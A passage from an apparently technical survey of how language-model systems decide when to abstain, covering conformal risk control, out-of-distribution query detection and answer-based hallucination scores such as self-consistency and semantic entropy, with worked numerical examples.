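Under Chow's rule with *L* = 1, the model answers the eight questions with the highest confidence and scores 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 2 for answering all ten. With *L* = 9, it answers three and scores 3, compared with −30 for all ten. With *L* = 3, it answers five and scores 1, which is less than the 3 it would have scored by stopping after three, because an answer with a confidence of 0.88 was wrong. Ten answers are too few to tell whether that was bad luck or a sign that the confidence scores are too high.

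AUROC measures how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of right answers a system declines when it catches at least 95% of the wrong ones. With four wrong answers, the system has to catch all four, so it must decline every answer scored 0.88 or lower. That includes three of the six right answers, a false-positive rate of 50%. For a detector of unfamiliar queries, the rate is the share of familiar queries it flags while catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

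The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve, where lower is better, as a popular summary. Averaging the selective-risk column gives an area of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ranking of these answers and 0.40 on average for a random one.

The curve dips between 40% and 60% coverage, where selective risk falls from 25% to 17% because the two extra answers are right. The value in the last column never falls as the system answers more questions, which makes it easier to control than selective risk.

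### Good calibration with a bad ranking

A model that gets 70% of questions right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because the score is the same for right and wrong answers. Under Chow's rule, the model answers everything if *L* is 1 and nothing if *L* is 3.

Suppose a model reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 98.5% would remove every error. But it is badly calibrated, and a designer who trusted the scores and set the threshold at 90% would let every error through. How well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones determines which combinations of coverage and risk any threshold can achieve. A designer can choose the right threshold from the scores alone only if they are well calibrated, but can use labelled examples to find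 a good threshold when they are not.

Real scores vary in both respects. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, agreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the probability the model assigned to its answer. On science and mathematics questions, the AUROC for agreement was only 0.60.

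### Certifying a threshold on held-out questions

The top three answers in the table are all correct, but this is weak evidence that answers with confidence above 0.9 are always correct. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of getting *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.1 and solving for *r* gives an upper bound on the error rate at 90% confidence. The bound is 54% after three correct answers in a row, 7.4% after 30, and 1% after 230.

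The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, extends this to samples that contain errors. It is the error rate at which a sample of the same size would contain as few errors as observed, or fewer, only 10% of the time. One error in 30 accepted answers raises the bound from 7.4% to 12.4%.

Designers usually want to test many thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage, but each added test raises the chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. They can control this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests 101 thresholds with a total failure chance of 5%, so each gets 5%/101. Each test then needs more data. To certify an error rate below 10%, a single threshold chosen in advance needs 29 accepted answers without an error, while each of the 101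 needs 73. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses binary search, so it makes only about ten tests on 1,000 labelled questions. However, selective risk can rise and fall as the threshold increases, so the search can miss a threshold that would have passed.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use Learn-then-Test, which avoids dividing the failure chance among the thresholds. They pick candidate thresholds on one half of the calibration data and test them on the other half, from the strictest to the most permissive, stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is no higher than the failure chance for a single test.

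No statistical method can certify a low error rate for free if the model is often wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the target is a 10% error rate among its answers. Even with a perfect ranking, it can keep all 60 right answers and at most six wrong ones, so it must decline at least 34. Kotte gives the general minimum for an overall error rate μ and a target α:

share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

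On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% target for selective risk would require declining at least 78% of questions. If the confidence scores rank answers imperfectly, the system has to decline even more. Only four of the ten invented answers are wrong, but the system has to decline seven to get selective risk below 10%.

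Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target using three statistical bounds. The most successful bound certified 80, and none of these exceeded its target on the test questions. At a 10% target, almost no question-answering combinations passed.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, developed a procedure that limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, the quantity in the last column of the table. They tested it with Google's Gemini Pro:

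1. The model answers a question once with randomness turned off, then ten more times with randomness on.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten extra answers match the first. This count is the confidence score. A cheaper version asks for the count in a single prompt and averages over the probabilities that the model gives to each number.
3. The researchers repeat this for *n* calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the questions that the system would answer wrongly. Declined questions count as zero.
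4. They choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the target α.
5. The system answers a new question with the first response if its score reaches the threshold, and declines otherwise.

The added 1 treats the new question as if the system will get it wrong. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 questions is equally likely, the expected share of wrong answers is at most α. The proof also requires that the share of wrong answers never rise as the threshold rises, which is true of this share but not of selective risk. To answer anything at a 5% target, the procedure needs at least 19 calibration questions, because with fewer, 1/(*n* + 1) exceeds 5% even if there are no errors. In the experiments, it declined everything with 10 or 15 calibration questions and began answering with 20.

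Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere. The puzzles often get long answers. The table gives average results for their largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Questions and target | Score | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those answered |
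|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matching answers (cheaper version) | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability of the answer | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matching answers (cheaper version) | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability of the answer | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

The share of wrong answers among all questions stayed below the target in every row. Counting matches allowed far more answers on the long-answer puzzles, but not on trivia. A person who gets an answer cares about the share of given answers that are wrong (last column), which was one in five on TriviaQA despite the 10% target. The procedure can meet its target by declining many questions, even if the answers it does give are unreliable.

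The results also depend on how the researchers decide whether an answer is right. On Temporal Sequences, the model judged whether its own answer matched the correct one. Using 100 hand-checked answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, which would put it above the target. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same issue for models that write database queries, where the labels used to mark a query as correct determine the reported risk.

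Later methods control the error rate among accepted answers directly. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one that scores each accepted wrong answer as 1 − α, each accepted right answer as −α, and each declined question as 0. If the average score is zero or less, the error rate among accepted answers is at most α. Small mistakes in estimating this average can matter a great deal when the system answers few questions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula by which an excess of one percentage point in the average can become an excess of five points in the error rate if the system answers only 20% of questions. It proposes a method that adds a safety margin to compensate.

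A system with a certified average error rate can also do badly on one group of questions. If 90% of accepted answers concern geography and 2% of those are wrong, while 10% concern medicine and 30% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is 4.8%, which would meet a 5% target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to control risk within groups.

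A system can also use a certified threshold to make an answer less specific instead of declining. The system in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) replaces low-confidence details with vaguer ones, as a person might give a decade instead of a date. Over 500 runs per dataset, the observed risk stayed close to the target.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Out-of-distribution queries break this assumption, so the guarantees are weakest where they are most needed. A threshold certified on questions about capital cities may let through many wrong answers about villages if the model is just as confident about both.

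Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured the effect in 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They used a related method that returns a set of options instead of one answer, and the set should include the right option 90% of the time. They calibrated the method on one subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. Every model had pairs where the sets included the right option well under 90% of the time, and several models fell below 90% on more than half of the pairs.

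Their repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish calibration questions from new ones. This raised the median share for every model, mostly by helping where the standard method had failed, but it also made the sets somewhat larger. The repair needs a batch of the new questions in advance, though not their answers. It can still fall short if the model's scores behave differently in the new subject, because a calibration question may be worded like a new one but be much easier for the model.

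In Kotte's harsher test, which calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong, so meeting the target would have required declining at least a third of them, even if the confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

An adaptive method, which is meant to tighten the threshold after errors and relax it otherwise, also failed in 14 of the 16 cases at every speed of adjustment Kotte tried. It worked much better on gradual drift, where it cut the share of settings that missed the target from 60% to 4%. (The update formula in the paper loosens the threshold after an error. The results on gradual drift suggest a misprint.)

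A third method declined whenever it could not certify its error rate from the evidence so far, and it never exceeded the target in the 16 cases. On other data, where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of questions. However, it has to be told the right answer to every question afterwards, including those it declined. Kotte proves that no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts if it gets feedback only on the questions it answers, and few deployed assistants get even that much feedback.

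Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, asked when an operator can certify a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate, so that a system cannot meet the error limit by declining almost everything. They assumed that the mix of questions changes but that each kind of question stays as hard as before. They proved that even then, if the operator knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of question has become, there are cases that no valid procedure can certify, however much data it uses.

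Liu and colleagues' method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the exact change in the mix, and eight when it had to estimate the change. None of the certificates was wrong. When they calibrated on questions about Wikipedia passages and moved to questions about news articles, the method certified nothing. That result is useful to an operator deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't supply a threshold that works.

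Saeed and colleagues studied small models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as to route a customer's message. They calibrated on familiar tasks plus two unfamiliar ones, then tested on further shifts, such as new subjects and requests that no option covered. With a 10% target, a certified threshold on the model's highest option probability failed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A score that combined several signs of uncertainty failed in 3 to 5. Better scores and more varied calibration data can therefore reduce failures, but Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data do not represent.

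They also measured how far each input lay from the calibration data, but left this distance out of the confidence score because some distant inputs were easy and some knowledge questions close to the calibration data drew confident wrong answers. Using the distance to switch to a stricter threshold changed little. A test that compared how often the model had recently chosen each option with how often it usually did detected 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on confidence or distance missed these shifts.

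## Detecting unfamiliar queries from the input

A confidence threshold is least reliable on questions unlike the ones used to set it, which is a reason to look for such questions before answering. Input detectors compare each query with a reference collection and score how unfamiliar it is. Researchers developed most of these scoring methods for classifiers, which sort text or images into fixed categories, and later adapted them to models that write text.

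### The highest softmax probability

Suppose a classifier sorts a railway's messages into tickets, refunds and lost property. It gives each category *k* a raw score *z*ₖ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used a classifier's highest softmax probability as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the score is 0.67. A low score suggests an unfamiliar message. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as a baseline that was still hard to beat.

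By itself, the highest probability is a poor measure of confidence. Doubling the three logits raises it from 67% to 87% without changing their order. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities.

On text, the score detected unfamiliar inputs better when they differed more from the training data. It separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95 when the classifier was trained on film reviews. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects, it separated posts on those subjects from posts on five others with an AUROC of 0.75. For a program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, it separated the newspaper's words from words in blogs with an AUROC of only 0.61, because the blogs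 were close in style to the newspaper.

### Distance from reference queries

Other detectors use a model's hidden states. Averaging these states over a query's tokens represents the query as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Similar queries tend to lie close together, so a detector can measure how far a new query lies from the reference queries.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the reference cloud into account. The designer calculates the cloud's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of a new point *x* is

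*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Suppose the points have only two coordinates and the reference queries are about train tickets. Their mean is (10, 20), each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the covariance is 4, so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. For a point that differs from the mean by *a* in the first coordinate and *b* in the second, the formula becomes

*D*² = (5*a*² − 8*ab* + 5*b*²)/9

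An ordinary ticket query at (13, 23) has *a* = 3 and *b* = 3, so *D*² = (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2. A question about the boiling point of water at (13, 17) has *a* = 3 and *b* = −3, so *D*² = (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18. Both points are at a straight-line distance of 4.2 units from the mean, but the second breaks the pattern of the reference queries. If those queries follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 5% of them have a *D*² above 6. A detector with that cutoff would accept the ticket query and flag the boiling-point question.

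A query can also be far from the reference queries because it is unusual in general. To correct for this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) starts with the query's squared distance to the reference cloud and subtracts its squared distance to a background cloud, made from a broad sample of web text. This difference is the relative Mahalanobis distance. In the table, the background cloud has a mean of (12, 18), variances of 10 and no covariance.

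| Hypothetical query | Point | *D*² from ticket queries | *D*² from background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ticket query | (13, 23) | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Boiling point of water | (13, 17) | 18.0 | 0.2 | 17.8 |
| Ticket query full of typos | (22, 32) | 32.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The plain distance ranks the misspelled ticket query as the least familiar of the three. The relative distance gives the boiling-point question by far the highest score.

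A nearest-neighbour detector stores all the reference points instead of summarising them. For each new query, it outputs the distance to the closest reference point, or to a slightly farther one, such as the tenth closest, so that one stray point matters less. This can help when the reference queries fall into separate groups. If half are near (0, 0) and half near (10, 0), a new query at (5, 0) lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest neighbour is about 5 units away.

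### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used two versions of the same model. One is the pretrained base and the other has had further training on text from the assistant's subject, such as legal documents. The detector takes a text *x*, calculates the probability that each model gives to the whole text, and outputs the ratio

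*S*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) under the base model / *p*(*x*) under the fine-tuned model

A high ratio of the base model's probability to the fine-tuned model's suggests unfamiliar text. If a contract clause has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the base model and 10⁻³⁴ under the fine-tuned model, the ratio is one millionth. If a recipe has probabilities of 10⁻³⁸ and 10⁻⁴⁰, the ratio is 100.

A single model's probability is unreliable because each extra token lowers it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used long newsgroup posts as familiar text and short film review extracts as unfamiliar text. With Llama 2 7B, the probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

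However, dividing by the fine-tuned model's probability can make spam harder to detect. Spammers deliberately misspell words, which can make a message improbable under both models and leave the ratio at a normal value. On a collection of text messages, with no spam in the training data, the 7B model's probability alone detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. The relative Mahalanobis distance should have a similar weakness, since it also discounts text that is unusual in general.

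### Early results on text generation

Ren and colleagues tested distance scores on PEGASUS, a model they had fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They compared these scores with perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words of its own summary. The table shows how well each score separated BBC articles from other texts, measured by AUROC.

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | Articles from 38 publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
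|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than chance on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, because the model tended to give higher probabilities to its summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

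Detecting an unfamiliar article is different from predicting a bad summary. Ren and colleagues had people rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how well each score's ranking of the summaries agreed with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all sources, agreement was 0.336 for the input's relative distance and 0.300 for perplexity. Among the familiar BBC articles alone, it was 0.015 for distance and 0.256 for perplexity. The distance helped to identify sources that PEGASUS summarised badly, but was almost useless for identifying bad summaries of familiar articles.

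Ren and colleagues then combined the two scores by adding their percentile ranks, which raised the agreement across all sources to 0.358. They used the term "selective generation" for using such a score to decide when to withhold an output. With a version of the score that used the distance of the summary, the system declined the Reddit stories and chat dialogues first.

They also tested a translation model, and none of their scores reliably detected legal text as unfamiliar. The relative distance of the input, for example, had an AUROC of 0.389. The legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated it well, so flagging it would have withheld good translations.

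Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. The familiar text was either film-review sentences or newsgroup posts. When the unfamiliar text came from a different dataset, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.991 for every model, without fine-tuning.

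A harder test used the banking requests from CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant sorted into 150 purposes, and treated half of the banking purposes as familiar and half as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.896 for the 7B model and 0.951 for the 65B model. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar requests, the 7B model also accepted 57% of the unfamiliar ones, and the 65B model accepted 26%. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the familiar requests raised its AUROC to 0.958.

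Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two points from the origin, did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance in most of these tests. It also worked with a single example of each category, which is too little data to estimate how a category's points are spread. The highest softmax probability did much worse without fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.720 on the banking requests for the 7B model, because the model had not learned to answer with the category names.

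The likelihood ratio also did better on distant subjects than on close ones. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reported nearly perfect detection when the unfamiliar text came from a different dataset, but an AUROC of 0.917 for out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. An earlier detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.982 on the same requests, but it had an advantage because it was also given the purpose of each familiar request.

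The ratio worked less well on short questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested MetaMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, with competition problems as the familiar questions and general yes-or-no questions as the unfamiliar ones. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13. They then had the model answer each question and calculated the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.75. Including the answer helped because the model's answers to unfamiliar questions were often strange. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated a percentage of the 50 states and concluded that there were 30 plants.

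The same measure failed on a model fine-tuned for law, where its AUROC on the yes-or-no questions was again 0.13. The ratio for the answer alone scored 0.89 there and 0.61 on MetaMath. An operator would need to test these variants on examples of unfamiliar questions before choosing one. Any variant that needs an answer also loses the main practical advantage of an input detector, running before the model writes anything. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies out-of-distribution methods directly to the generated answer and reports strong results on reasoning tasks.

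### Newer detectors on older models

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated most of Ren and colleagues' summarisation tests and identified a weakness in averaging. If each familiar text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has two, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both kinds of text average to (0, 0). A detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart. The AP-OOD method learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

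With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance of the input accepted 92% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and the new method accepted 13%. The average rates over four sources of unfamiliar text were 40% and 5%. Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on the inputs, accepting 61%, but slightly better on the summaries. Translation remained difficult, and even the new method accepted 75% of the unfamiliar sentences when it used the input.

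In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down each layer's hidden states into a large set of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They kept each text's ten strongest features per layer and counted which transitions between features tended to occur from one layer to the next in familiar text. A text with many unusual transitions gets a high unfamiliarity score. The method was competitive with the likelihood ratio on three datasets that split a single source into familiar and unfamiliar categories. It did much worse on CLINC150 with the 2B model, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to features too coarse to separate 150 narrow purposes.

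PEGASUS dates from 2020 and Gemma 2 from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current assistants. The improvement from 7B to 65B parameters in the LLaMA tests suggests that better models may separate close subjects more reliably. Even with better hidden states, developers would still have to choose what to compare a query with.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean unknown

PEGASUS had a clear reference collection, the BBC articles used to fine-tune it. A general assistant has no equivalent. Its developer trains it on a vast range of text, usually without publishing the collection, and then trains it further in several stages with different data. Hofmann and colleagues list all of these as obstacles to using their method on large language models. An operator can still use a sample of past queries as the reference, but the score then measures how much a query resembles that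 sample, not whether the model can answer it.

Some queries fall near the boundary of even a well-chosen reference collection. Liu, Zhan and colleagues give the example of "what is the balance on my bills", which LLaMA confused with a request for a bank balance. The two requests need different information but share most of their words and meaning.

The most serious problem for hallucination is that people ask about unknown facts in ordinary words, as with Kalai's birthday. "Which platform did the 8.15 to Leeds leave from on 3 March 1987?" would resemble a railway's past queries, but a model is very unlikely to have learned the answer. An easy question can also look unfamiliar if it is full of typos. A distance score doesn't use labels for which questions the model gets right, but a probe trained on those labels can be used to look for signs of knowledge in the same hidden states.

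In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they measured distance on answers. They compared 46 scores on three models and four tasks, including short factual questions and questions about things that do not exist. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because the same model produced it. Their models were Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and they measured the hidden states of answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about queries.

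### When checking the query is worthwhile

An input detector is most useful when the operator cares about the subject of a query. For the railway's ticketing assistant, a set of past ticket queries is a sensible reference. Fine-tuned models suit this use because their training examples already provide a reference. If the assistant answers from a collection of documents, the operator can compare queries with those documents instead.

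Measuring the distance between a query's hidden states and a reference also adds very little computation, because the model has to compute those states before it can answer. The system can then stop before generating anything. The likelihood ratio takes more computation because it requires running two models. An operator who can't see the main model's hidden states can use a separate small model. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use a compact model to turn requests into points, learn boundaries around several clusters of in-scope requests, and reject anything outside them. They report that their method outperformed the ones they compared it with on CLINC150 and two other datasets.

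A detector's flag is often too unreliable to justify refusing a query. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banking queries are out of scope, and a detector performs as well as LLaMA 65B did with the Mahalanobis distance. It would catch about 37 of the 50 but also flag about 48 of the 950 legitimate queries, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The assistant could instead ask the customer to clarify, which would inconvenience a legitimate customer less than a refusal. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the detector's score to choose whether a specialised model or a general one should answer.

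## Detecting likely errors from the answer

A question about Kalai's birthday gives an input detector little evidence of a likely error, but the model's answer gives more. The model may have assigned the date a low probability, and it may give a different date if asked again. Confidence scores based on such signs usually need no labelled examples. Unless noted otherwise, the AUROC figures below measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

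### The probability of the answer's tokens

A model already computes token probabilities when it generates an answer, so a score based on them takes almost no extra computation. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a product of 35%. Three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% have a product of 36%, even though one of them is much less likely than any token in the longer answer. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean, which is 90% for the long answer and 71% for the short one. Another option is to use the probability of the least likely token, which is 90% for the long answer and 50% for the short one.

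*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains that such scores can reveal invented facts because a model that hasn't learned a fact tends to spread its probability over many words, so whichever word it picks has a low probability.

How well perplexity, a length-normalised score, detects errors depends heavily on the model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on three sets of factual questions and found an average AUROC of 0.784 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.635 for Mistral 7B.

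Instruction tuning often makes the probabilities less informative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined the probabilities that open models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question, though Mistral's did not. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated.

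A simple correction sometimes improves a model's calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that dividing the logits of an early Anthropic model trained with RLHF by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed its calibration on three tests.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer most times it is asked, whereas invented details are likely to vary. The simplest score, self-consistency, is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven answers out of ten give the same year, the score is 0.7. The score needs only the text of the answers, so it works with assistants that don't provide their probabilities.

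Two long passages will rarely match word for word, even if they agree on the facts. SelfCheckGPT therefore checks one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes a passage with randomness turned off, then 20 more with randomness on.
2. For each sentence in the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the other 20 passages supports it.
3. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. A high average suggests that the sentence is a hallucination.

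Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. They scored each detection method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged sentences are wrong across all thresholds. A random detector would score 73%. Scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities reached 83% to 88%, and SelfCheckGPT reached 93%. For whole passages, SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.78, compared with 0.57 for the average token probability.

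The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one meant generating 20 extra passages and making 160 judgments. A version that used a small model trained to recognise contradictions needed less computation and was almost as good, at 92.5%. Using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Manakul and colleagues also tried to avoid sampling by using another model's probabilities in place of GPT-3's. The average token probability from LLaMA 30B had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human labels. They suggest that LLaMA gave low probabilities to ordinary words because it would have phrased the passage differently.

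### Semantic entropy

A model can also phrase the same answer in several ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings of tokens, but they don't show any doubt about the capital. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their method has three steps:

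1. The model answers the question ten times with randomness on. It also answers once with very little randomness, and this is the answer that the score is meant to check.
2. A language model sorts the ten answers into groups. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one.
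3. The detector calculates the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings.

One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse is not true, so these answers go into separate groups. If one direction were enough, a group that began with "It launched in 1998" could also include "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", which contradict each other. The comparison includes the question because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about France's capital.

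If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The unit is the nat, which comes from using the natural logarithm. The table shows four ways that ten answers could fall into groups.

| Sizes of the groups | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −0.4 ln 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.367 + 0.722 | 1.09 |
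| Ten groups of 1 | ln 10 | 2.30 |

If nine of ten answers are Paris and one is Lyon, the entropy is 0.33. If ten answers about Kalai's birthday give one date four times and two other dates three times each, the entropy is 1.09. Without grouping answers by meaning, nine differently worded answers of "Paris" and one of "Lyon" would have an entropy of 2.30, the same as if the model had named ten different cities.

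This version only counts answers, while the standard version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. They tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

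For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, rather than writing a second biography, which might cover different parts of the person's life. The entropy of those answers and the original claim predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

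The method requires a lot of computation. Ten answers with ten different meanings require 45 comparisons, each in two directions, in addition to generating the answers.

### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The model receives the question and its proposed answer, followed by "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability it assigns to (A). This takes one short extra step and requires access to token probabilities.

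Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on questions with short answers. The model can then consider how well the answers agree, but generating the extra answers takes more computation. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 even with sampled answers and worked examples in the prompt.

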